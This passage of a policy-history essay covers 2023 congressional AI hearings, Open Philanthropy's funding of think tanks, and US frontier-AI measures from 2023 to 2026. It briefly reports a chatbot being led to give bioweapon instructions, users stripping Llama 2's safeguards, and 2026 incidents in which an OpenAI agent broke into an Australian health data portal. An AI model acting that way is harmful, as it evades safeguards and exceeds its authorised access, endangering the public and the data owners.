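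The witnesses agreed on DNA screening. Alstott wanted companies to screen any genetic material above a set length, for instance 50 base pairs (the paired chemical units of DNA). He also wanted sellers of DNA-making machines to check their customers, since someone who owns such a machine doesn't need to order DNA from a company. Screening works the same way whether an attacker learned his method from a chatbot or a library, so Congress could have required it without deciding which witness was right about chatbots.

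### What Alstott's thresholds would have covered

Alstott's other four requests concerned AI itself:

1. Owners of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips would report them to the government, protect them from hackers and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation.
2. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to guard against theft and leaks.
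3. Independent assessors would examine these models before training, at intervals during it and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could hold back a model that was not safe enough.
4. Companies and agencies would have a protected channel for telling each other about safety problems.

The first two thresholds are fairly well matched. A run of 10²⁶ operations that takes 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about 117 days would take 10,000 of them about 293 days. A cluster of the minimum size could therefore complete a run above the second threshold in less than a year, and the government would know about the cluster before the run began.

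The thresholds fit less well with Alstott's warning about biology. He said that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than any developer had yet used, so the security rules and assessments would not have covered any of the models that he said could already help an attacker. Hassan gave the example of a researcher who had told a Senate forum the week before that his team got instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI system for $800 and a few hours' work. Alstott answered that the government should identify dangerous models and stop their release, which would have come too late for a model already online.

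Alstott's proposal makes more sense as preparation for larger models. A rule that covers nothing when it passes gives regulators time to hire staff and develop tests without interrupting anyone's business. But it does not address the danger he described as already present.

### Who should be in charge

Romney told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that this might be an overstatement. He did not think senators could master the stages of AI development and write safeguards for each one. He said that as a chief executive, he would first put someone in charge and let that person hire experts. He asked where in the government that person should sit.

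Alstott thought existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, such as medical devices and self-driving cars. But he thought no agency had clear authority to stop someone from releasing a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. Congress could give that authority to the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department, BIS (the export-control agency) or an independent agency.

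Allen also favoured a new agency, or a new office inside an existing one, but he warned that the government had too few people who understood AI. The JAIC was authorised to have 100 staff, but the armed forces had filled posts with people who might know nothing about the subject, and no course existed to teach them. He did not offer a detailed proposal that day because he had just hired researchers to develop one.

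Murdick wanted to begin by gathering information. Companies would report incidents in which AI caused harm, with some reports required by law, and the government would help build a profession of independent auditors. Officials would also list the powers that agencies already had. If Congress created a new agency, Murdick advised increasing its funding in stages, because a new office with a billion dollars is likely to make expensive mistakes. He also suggested licensing users rather than developers, with something like a driving licence to show that a person had learned when to trust a particular kind of model.

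The Republican senator James Lankford asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI" because Congress would eventually have to put something in a statute. Alstott replied that physics has no concept of a responsible rocket launch. He said regulators refuse to approve launches over people's houses, and they could identify the equivalent dangers for AI. When Allen later argued that officials needed flexibility in deciding how to share government data, Lankford said the idea of bureaucratic flexibility made his hair stand on end. His distrust of wide official discretion was a political obstacle that Romney's plan did not address. Romney wanted to delegate the details because Congress could not write them, but a licensing law would need support from senators with both views.

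Romney also questioned what American rules could achieve. Allen had suggested that makers of deepfake software leave out the faint flush that each heartbeat sends through a real face, which computers can detect but viewers can't see. Romney objected that Chinese, Russian and Iranian programmers would put the flush back in. Allen conceded the point about governments but said the rule would still stop amateurs who can download such software but not write it. His argument is reasonable for petty fraud, but most of the political forgeries in his testimony came from the kind of opponent the rule would not stop.

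### The battlefield hearing

Allen, the only September witness who had worked at the JAIC, wanted a new agency because general-purpose models differed from the systems he knew from the Pentagon. The JAIC had mostly built single-purpose systems, such as ones that found military vehicles in satellite images, and he thought existing regulation worked well for these. But ChatGPT would give advice on medicine, money or the design of a nuclear submarine, and he thought no existing regulator was a good fit for it.

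In his written statement, Allen urged the government to adopt AI faster wherever it could help, and said this did not conflict with reducing the risks. He cited the Pentagon's Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, as an example of how AI would change warfare. He did not discuss how the Pentagon would test so many drones in that time, although Horowitz and Scharre had worried about this kind of haste in 2021.

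The fears were very different at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing two months earlier, on 18 July. The committee's *Man and Machine* (2024) shows members and witnesses mostly discussing how to adopt AI before China did. Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's chief executive, testified that China was spending about three times as much as the US government on AI. He put AI's share of the military budget at 1 to 2 percent in China and 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the United States. These figures are consistent only if China's military budget is roughly a third of America's.

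Wang wanted the Pentagon to collect the 22 terabytes of data it produced each day, most of which it wasted, and prepare them for training AI. His company, Scale AI, sold the Pentagon that service. He also called for testing every AI system before the Pentagon bought it, and Scale AI was building a platform for testing language models. The advice may still be sound, since the NSCAI and RAND had also found the Pentagon's testing inadequate. But Scale AI stood to gain from it in a way that Alstott's employer would not have gained from a licensing rule.

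None of the three witnesses mentioned biological weapons in their opening remarks. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute named misinformation and cyberattacks as the most acute risks. When the Democrat Elissa Slotkin asked what worried the witnesses most about military AI, Kitchen said a more efficient enemy with better supply lines. Wang listed Chinese drone swarms and radar, and said he also worried that the United States would deploy systems without testing them properly.

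The witnesses in both hearings knew that some models were free to download, but they drew different conclusions. Wang told Andy Kim, a Democrat, that anyone could obtain Falcon 40B, a language model from the United Arab Emirates. He found this tolerable because a model needs military data to be useful in war, and the Pentagon has more of it than anyone else. That reasoning applies to targeting and logistics, but not to Alstott's lone attacker, who would want biology from the open scientific literature. Likewise, when Ro Khanna asked whether some AI should require a security clearance, as nuclear technology does, Wang pointed to the existing protection for systems trained on classified data, which does not cover a chatbot trained on the public internet.

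Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair, made the one attempt to join the two subjects. He asked whether the Pentagon's ethical principles could become the basis of rules for allied countries, given his constituents' fear of uncontrolled AI. Wang agreed, and said the principles needed a testing system to enforce them. Slotkin praised the JAIC for writing guidelines but called them "real top-level stuff". No one at the hearing asked how such principles would apply to a civilian chatbot.

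Khanna also reported that Elon Musk had told him and Gallagher to expect artificial general intelligence in five or six years. Wang called the term ill-defined and thought predictions about it often distracted from more important questions. The other two witnesses considered Musk's date "aspirational". Less than two years later, Wang, Schmidt and Hendrycks predicted that sabotage would be used to prevent superintelligence.

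Wang and Murdick made the same mistaken forecast about China. Wang expected Beijing to "squash a lot of the technology" because chatbots are hard to censor, although he had just testified that China had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020. Murdick told the House Science Committee in June, and the Senate in September, that such models did not seem to be a priority for China's leaders. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since released models close to the American frontier. Murdick had used the forecast to argue that fear of China should not prevent oversight at home, and that argument now needs different support.

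### From safer chips to a chip-tracking bill

Loss of control received less attention in September than biological weapons did. Murdick said that nobody knew how to build superintelligent systems, and that researchers should monitor the possibility while Congress dealt with present harms. When Hassan asked how to make AI fundamentally safer, Alstott recommended interpretability research, which tries to find out how a model represents ideas and makes plans. He compared it to neuroscience without the surgery, and cautioned that it would fail if models became more complex faster than the methods improved.

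Hassan was more interested in hardware, and wanted Congress eventually to require that AI chips run only systems that were safe by design. Matheny had proposed a similar idea to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee in June, as one of three ambitious research projects. It would embed controls in the chips to prevent anyone from developing a large model without safeguards. Murdick told Hassan that he knew of no clear way to do this and that it would need basic research. A chip performs much the same multiplications for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so it is hard to design one that runs only safe models.

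In January 2024, CNAS researchers proposed renewable chip licences, a more practical design. The bill closest to this request is the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach to the defence act. The 2023 testimony may have made hardware controls familiar to members, but the smuggling of chips to China is a more obvious reason for the bill. The bill is also much narrower than what Hassan and Matheny had in mind. Tracking could help officials find a smuggled chip, but the owner of a legal one could still use it to train any model.

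## Who paid for the work, and the dispute over influence

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, paid for AI research at CNAS, CSET and RAND. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about human extinction. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October 2023, described critics' fears that these grants were steering Congress towards distant dangers and rules that would favour a few AI companies.

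### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's grants to CNAS for work on AI and related risks come to about $14.4 million.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Richard Danzig's report on technological risk, a workshop and speeches |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Danzig's further work with officials |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
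| September 2021 | $101,187 | A working group on military AI, over 18 months |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| After July 2022 | $8,324,325 | Further work on AI policy and governance, over three years |
| Date unconfirmed | $24,350 | Planning possible projects on AI governance |

The July 2022 grant was nearly six times the total of the four grants dated before it. Open Philanthropy first listed it at $4,816,710. *Center for a New American Security*, a record from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gives the higher figure and dates the increase to April 2024. The date of the working-group grant comes from *Grant*, a Longterm Wiki database entry.

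A third of the July 2022 grant is about $1.72 million, or about 12 percent of CNAS's $14.4 million revenue in the year to September 2023. The revenue figure comes from ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*, which uses tax filings. Actual payments varied. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* lists one of $1,918,660 for 2024, nearly 14 percent of that year's revenue. A third of the later grant would be almost 20 percent of a year's revenue.

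CNAS could probably have survived without Open Philanthropy's money, but CSET might never have opened. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which was almost all of its funding. RAND was already long established when it received $5.5 million for AI research in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants.

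### The other donors

CNAS publishes its donors' names each year, grouped by gift size. From October 2022 to September 2023, Open Philanthropy was in the top group, $500,000 and above, along with the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, an Air Force office and a charitable fund. Google's charitable arm and the Japanese embassy each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, South Korea's foreign ministry and Taiwan's office in Washington each gave between $100,000 and $249,999.

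CSET also donated to CNAS, and was in the same donor group as Google's charity. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may also have reached CNAS through CSET.

CSIS has a similar mix of donors. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Amazon, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX in its top group, which starts at $250,000. Google, Microsoft and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML are in the next group, and Meta and Nvidia gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Romesh Wadhwani gave $5 million for Gregory Allen's AI centre, which is far above the top group's minimum and close to the size of the grant CNAS received in July 2022.

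These donors did not all want the same policies. Nvidia and ASML lost sales in China because of chip controls that Allen defended. CNAS took money from Qualcomm, Intel and the chip industry's trade association while its researchers supported limits on chip exports. Allen also recommended licensing for the most advanced models, although Wadhwani made his fortune in software.

Defence companies have a more obvious interest in the advice to adopt military AI quickly. Northrop Grumman was among CNAS's largest donors in fiscal year 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. The company builds drones, so it could profit if the Pentagon bought more autonomous systems. Bordelon concentrated on Open Philanthropy, but the concern that donations shape research also applies to weapons makers.

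### The charge in Politico

Bordelon's article began with congressional staff. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government and think tanks. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows were working. Three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI with Josh Hawley, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. The House Science Committee, which heard from Matheny in June, had one too.

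Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to the risk of extinction would distract lawmakers from the harm AI was already doing through bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy. She also thought only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, which would strengthen their hold on the market.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He expected Congress to pass one law on AI and then lose interest, so a law about the wrong danger would use up the only opportunity. He also compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the NSCAI.

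Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By the time of the article, Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the 2020 grant for Scharre's projects, was on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just become a trustee of the body that oversees the company.

### Alstott's private proposal

Bordelon also reported that on 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed, unpublished licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the creator of eBay. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

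Congressional staff were reading about licensing nearly four weeks before Sam Altman asked the Senate for regulation. Experts often show officials unfinished work, and Alstott argued openly for government control of large models that September. But staffers were already forming opinions about a proposal that small developers and critics such as Raji had not seen and so could not respond to.

RAND received its $5.5 million AI grant in the same month. The plan was detailed and 40 staffers had seen it by 19 April, so work on it probably began before that month, and the grant is unlikely to have prompted it. Alstott may have known that the money was coming, but Bordelon described him as a well-known effective altruist, so he had his own reasons to worry about catastrophic risk.

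### The replies

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the organization funded many people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and called it "misguided" to suggest that its funders or grantees were acting for profit. He added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner.

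Hiday said that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing RAND's findings, and that the new grants had not affected its recommendations. He thought analysts could study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. CNAS replied that it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources if the purpose fitted its mission. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

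CSET has the best evidence for its claim. Bordelon mentioned that Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, had testified alongside Alstott on AI's long-term risks, but Murdick had disagreed with Alstott about how much chatbots would help terrorists. CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did, yet its director was less alarmed than Alstott. A donor can still influence a think tank whose experts disagree, for example by paying for studies of AI but not of housing.

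Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the organization did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants did not need any particular worldview. Senators' offices replied that fellows worked under senior aides and that the senators made their own decisions.

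### Who would gain from licensing

Levine argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller ones alone, while Raji expected the opposite. Each was right about some companies. Under the plan that CNAS researchers sent to the White House, developers would have needed licences only for training runs costing around $100 million or more. A start-up with a small model would have been exempt, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence. If assessments and lawyers cost $10 million per model, they would add 10 percent to the cost of the challenger's first $100 million run but only 1 percent to that of an established company's $1 billion run.

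The companies with ties to Open Philanthropy did not agree on licensing either. Altman supported it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". Clark's position makes it less likely that the think tanks were promoting licensing on Anthropic's behalf, although a company can benefit from a rule it opposes.

Other companies spent heavily to influence Congress. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, on all subjects, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a campaign against strict rules for frontier models, backed by Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Congressman Ted Lieu,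 who had called for regulation in 2023, was now asking exactly what harm a new law would prevent.

### Complaints about borrowed officials

The use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow outside experts, was controversial before Horizon existed. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) criticised Schmidt's philanthropic venture for indirectly paying people who worked in the White House science office.

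On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department and three other agencies about the subject. The committee announced the letters in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024 the White House said they had met the deadlines so far, although they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had made up the shortfall, and claimed that large technology companies were shaping policy from inside the government.

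The hiring figure is weak evidence for this, since Cruz himself acknowledged in his letter to the Commerce Secretary that agencies could have paused other projects or given existing employees more work. He also equated a billionaire's philanthropy with a technology company. His complaint about disclosure was stronger, because agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so Congress could not easily find out who was paying whom. He asked the agencies for names, duties and written agreements.

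In September Cruz wrote to Matheny to ask about RAND's part in drafting the executive order. He listed RAND's grants and Matheny's positions at Anthropic and Horizon, but wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of AI companies. In much of the letter he accused the administration of censoring social media, which has little to do with the grants.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published the documents on Ben Buchanan's White House appointment. It pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls Buchanan had helped design. Buchanan defended his conduct in office and replied that he had spent his whole career trying to ensure that the United States led China in AI.

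His published work supports this account of his career. He was calling computing power a source of leverage between nations in 2020, a year before Anthropic was founded, so he did not take the idea from the company. But CSET already depended on Open Philanthropy's funding in 2020, so the dates do not rule out the donor's influence on him.

### What the dates show

Danzig held his views before Open Philanthropy paid him to spread them. He had already drafted the report that became *Technology Roulette* when Open Philanthropy made its first grant in August 2017. It said its main reason for the grant was "broad alignment" with his concerns, and it thought his experience made him well suited to take the message to national-security officials. The money paid for revisions, a workshop and about four speeches.

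Scharre was also concerned about accidents before the grants, and published a report on failures of autonomous weapons in 2016. His January 2021 report with Michael Horowitz discussed confidence-building measures eight months before Open Philanthropy paid for a working group on them. The 2020 grant may have helped Scharre finish that report, but other donors were interested in the measures too. In September 2021, Carnegie Corporation of New York made a grant for unofficial talks among nuclear-armed states, meant to produce draft agreements on them (*Center for a New American Security*).

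The case for influence is stronger for the work on civilian AI. Open Philanthropy made its $5.1 million grant in July 2022, and in August CNAS announced a project that included compute governance, a subject with little connection to its studies of weapons. Scharre endorsed licensing nine months later. CNAS researchers may have already wanted to study compute and sought funding for it, or they may have chosen the subject because a donor cared about it. The $24,350 planning grant was for exploring possible projects on AI governance, so the donor may have had a chance to comment on the choice.

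Applications, early drafts and correspondence could show who suggested compute governance. A comparison with researchers whom Open Philanthropy narrowly turned down would be even more useful, because ChatGPT may have changed everyone's views in 2023, whether or not they had a grant. Suppose 10 of 20 funded researchers supported licensing that year. If 9 of 20 rejected applicants did too, the grants probably changed few minds. If only 2 did, the difference would be much harder to explain without the grants.

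The grants could have changed what Congress heard even if they changed no one's mind. CNAS's yearly spending rose from $8.7 million in 2021 to $13.8 million in 2024, and a third of the July 2022 grant equals about a third of that increase. The extra money pays for more analysts, reports and meetings with congressional aides, who have little time to look for other views. Groups concerned with civil rights held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, but Raji thought they had far less money and were less well organised.

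## Which proposals the US government adopted

Congress heard the experts' proposals on frontier models in 2023 but did not turn them into law. The White House instead collected promises from AI companies in July and issued an executive order in October. An executive order directs federal agencies to use powers they already have, so the next president can cancel it without asking Congress.

### The companies' promises

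On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or copying themselves. They also promised to share information about dangers with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the models' parameters) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish test results, study social harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

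The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model yet released. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without outside testing and still keep its word. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. This made the promise more meaningful for a company behind the leaders, whose next model might not surpass GPT-4.

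CNAS published its researchers' reactions on 24 July. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) were among those who welcomed the promises but found them insufficient. Scharre called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The White House had already described them as a first step towards binding obligations.

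Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had kept their promises, since a security measure may exist on paper but not stop a competent thief. Scharre also found a "gaping hole" in the White House announcement, which let companies release model weights as long as the release was intentional and they had considered the security risks. Meta, one of the seven signatories, had just released the weights of Llama 2, and users had quickly removed its safeguards.

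### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring companies to give the government information. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. This meant he didn't have to wait for Congress, but he used the law only to demand reports.

The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to impose the reporting duties within 90 days. Until the department set its own technical conditions, they applied to:

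- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- computing clusters in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second

Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write testing guidelines. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

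The lower biological threshold partly addressed the complaint that a rule designed for chatbots would miss dangerous specialised tools. Scharre estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $155 million in 2024. At that rate, a run of 10²³ would have cost about $155,000, so the rule could apply to a university laboratory. But the rule would not have covered a program like MegaSyn, which worked with chemical molecules rather than biological sequences.

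The cluster threshold was much higher than the experts had wanted. It equals the peak 16-bit speed of about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or half as many at 8-bit precision. Jeff Alstott of RAND had asked for reports from owners of about 10,000 advanced chips. An owner of 25,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would still have to report the model.

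For cloud companies, Biden used a different law, which gives presidents economic powers in emergencies involving foreign threats. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules that covered only foreign customers. American providers would have to report those who trained large models that might be useful for hacking, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities.

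Under this order, the government could learn about a dangerous model but had no clear power to stop its release. In Lawfare in January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek considered powers the government might try to use, such as the president's emergency powers and the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair business practices. Congress had designed none of them for this purpose. They wrote that building an apartment block gets more public oversight than building a frontier model. For the riskiest systems, they wanted a "safety case", in which the developer has to show that a model is safe enough and a regulator examines the evidence.

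### Proposals and measures compared

| Proposal | Early public statement by these experts | Government measure | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Fist, as a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Close, but voluntary |
| Reports on large training runs | Matheny, June 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Close |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Fist and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Partial; very high threshold |
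| Identity checks on cloud customers | Fist and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Partial; foreign customers only, through rules still to be written |
| Security of model weights | Fist and colleagues, July 2023 | Voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110 | Partial; promises and reports, but no minimum standard |
| Screening of DNA orders | Alstott and Murdick, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Partial; screening standards |
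| Licensing of frontier models | Scharre, May 2023 | None | None |

A match in the table does not prove that the experts influenced the government. It is stronger evidence of influence if the experts made the proposal before the government acted, if the measure repeats a detail that officials were unlikely to choose by chance, and if records show that the proposal reached the people who wrote the measure, but weaker if many other people were proposing the same thing.

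### RAND and the reporting rule

The evidence that think tanks influenced the order is strongest for the rule on training runs. Four months before the order, Jason Matheny of RAND suggested a threshold of about 10²⁶ operations to a House committee. CNAS suggested a lower threshold to the White House, in a different unit. The figure in the order is therefore better evidence of RAND's influence than of CNAS's.

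RAND also contributed to the order, though accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz's September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, cites a December 2023 Politico article on RAND's role. According to Cruz, Matheny had said days before Biden signed the order that RAND helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz was hostile to both RAND and the order, but RAND's spokesperson acknowledged giving some help.

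Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony, which is an exaggeration. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine models before, during and after training, and wanted the government to be able to hold back an unsafe one. The order's reporting rules included neither, and they covered only clusters several times larger than those he had in mind.

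*Frontier AI Regulation*, written partly by staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as an example two weeks after Matheny testified. AI governance researchers were also studying how to monitor training. Fist and colleagues credited a March 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit with one method for verifying how developers had used their chips. RAND may have brought the White House an idea that several groups had developed together.

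Officials also had their own views. Ben Buchanan, for example, had argued for using compute as leverage before he joined the White House. If officials already wanted a rule based on compute, they may have gone to RAND for a workable threshold and draft language. RAND would then have influenced the details of the rule more than the decision to have one.

### Where companies and officials mattered more

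The case for think-tank influence is much weaker on outside testing. CNAS researchers sent the White House their detailed plan on 20 July 2023, one day before the companies made their promises and almost certainly too late to affect the text. *Frontier AI Regulation* had come out only two weeks earlier, after the president and vice president had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May.

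The companies also promised things that some of them already did. Fist and colleagues acknowledged that frontier laboratories had voluntarily adopted many of the practices their paper recommended. They adapted their criteria for good tests from a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and other researchers, so these details were not unique to CNAS. In ASIS International's *Major Tech Companies Commit to Voluntarily Regulate Development of AI*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as contributing "specific and concrete practices" to the debate on new laws. Companies that help choose the first practices may find later regulation easier to meet.

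After the May meeting, the White House held another on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Fist pointed out that a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, so its owner has a commercial reason to protect its weights from theft. He also suggested export controls on the models themselves, which the Biden administration later included in its short-lived AI Diffusion Rule.

The cloud provisions had a precedent in the January 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, which both Biden and the CNAS researchers cited. Officials already knew of this policy, though the CNAS proposal may have encouraged them to extend it to AI training. Federal guidance on screening DNA orders predated the 2021 order.

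The government did not adopt licensing, even though it had more prominent support than most of the other proposals. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for it the day before Scharre cautiously endorsed it, and Allen, Alstott and the CNAS researchers all recommended some version. But licensing required a new law, while Biden could demand reports under an existing one, and this explains the government's choice better than the number or standing of each proposal's supporters.

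### What lasted after January 2025

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests for advanced models. It also created a consortium to help the institute, and CNAS announced on 8 February 2024 that it was joining (CNAS 2024). Membership gave CNAS a chance to contribute to testing methods. But the consortium had more than 200 members, including the leading AI companies, so membership is weak evidence that any one of them shaped the institute's work.

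NIST later reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that these agreements did not make the test results public or cover every frontier developer.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. He mentioned that order as background in another order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

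The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The administration's AI Action Plan assigned the centre to write evaluation guidelines for federal agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The centre has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on standards for testing models before release. Voluntary testing outlasted compulsory reporting, probably because it required little of the new administration and the companies had agreed to it.

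### The return of government testing in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI system with changing the administration's approach. An early draft order would have required government vetting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In a television interview quoted by the advocacy group Encode, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked of releasing models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

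The administration then scaled back its plans. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft ruled out compulsory licensing by late May, but that Trump still cancelled the signing ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected overnight. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

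Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

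Parts of this resemble fairly specific recommendations that CNAS researchers had made three years earlier. They suggested that the NSA help identify dangerous hacking abilities and that companies release models first to small, trusted groups. But the NSA is an obvious choice for judging hacking tools, and Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos on its own. Published accounts of the drafting describe a struggle between security officials and technology executives, and mention no role for think tanks.

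The Congressional Research Service points out that a developer can avoid the review by declining to take part. Another weakness is that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it. To correct this, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres do the technical assessment, at a cost of roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, while the NSA keeps the final decision. This would restore the outside evaluators CNAS wanted in 2023, but place them inside a classified system.

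According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. In 2023, Alstott told senators that no agency had clear authority to stop the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Under a licensing law, companies would know in advance when the government could intervene and would have a procedure for challenging its decision.

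The 2026 incidents with AI agents revived the debate over outside checks. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories and for developers and governments to coordinate safety standards. CNAS researchers had recommended outside evaluators in 2023, along with a regulator that could enforce minimum standards. Bipartisan legislation also raised the possibility of letting the government shut down dangerous AI systems, a power that neither Biden's order nor Trump's had given it.
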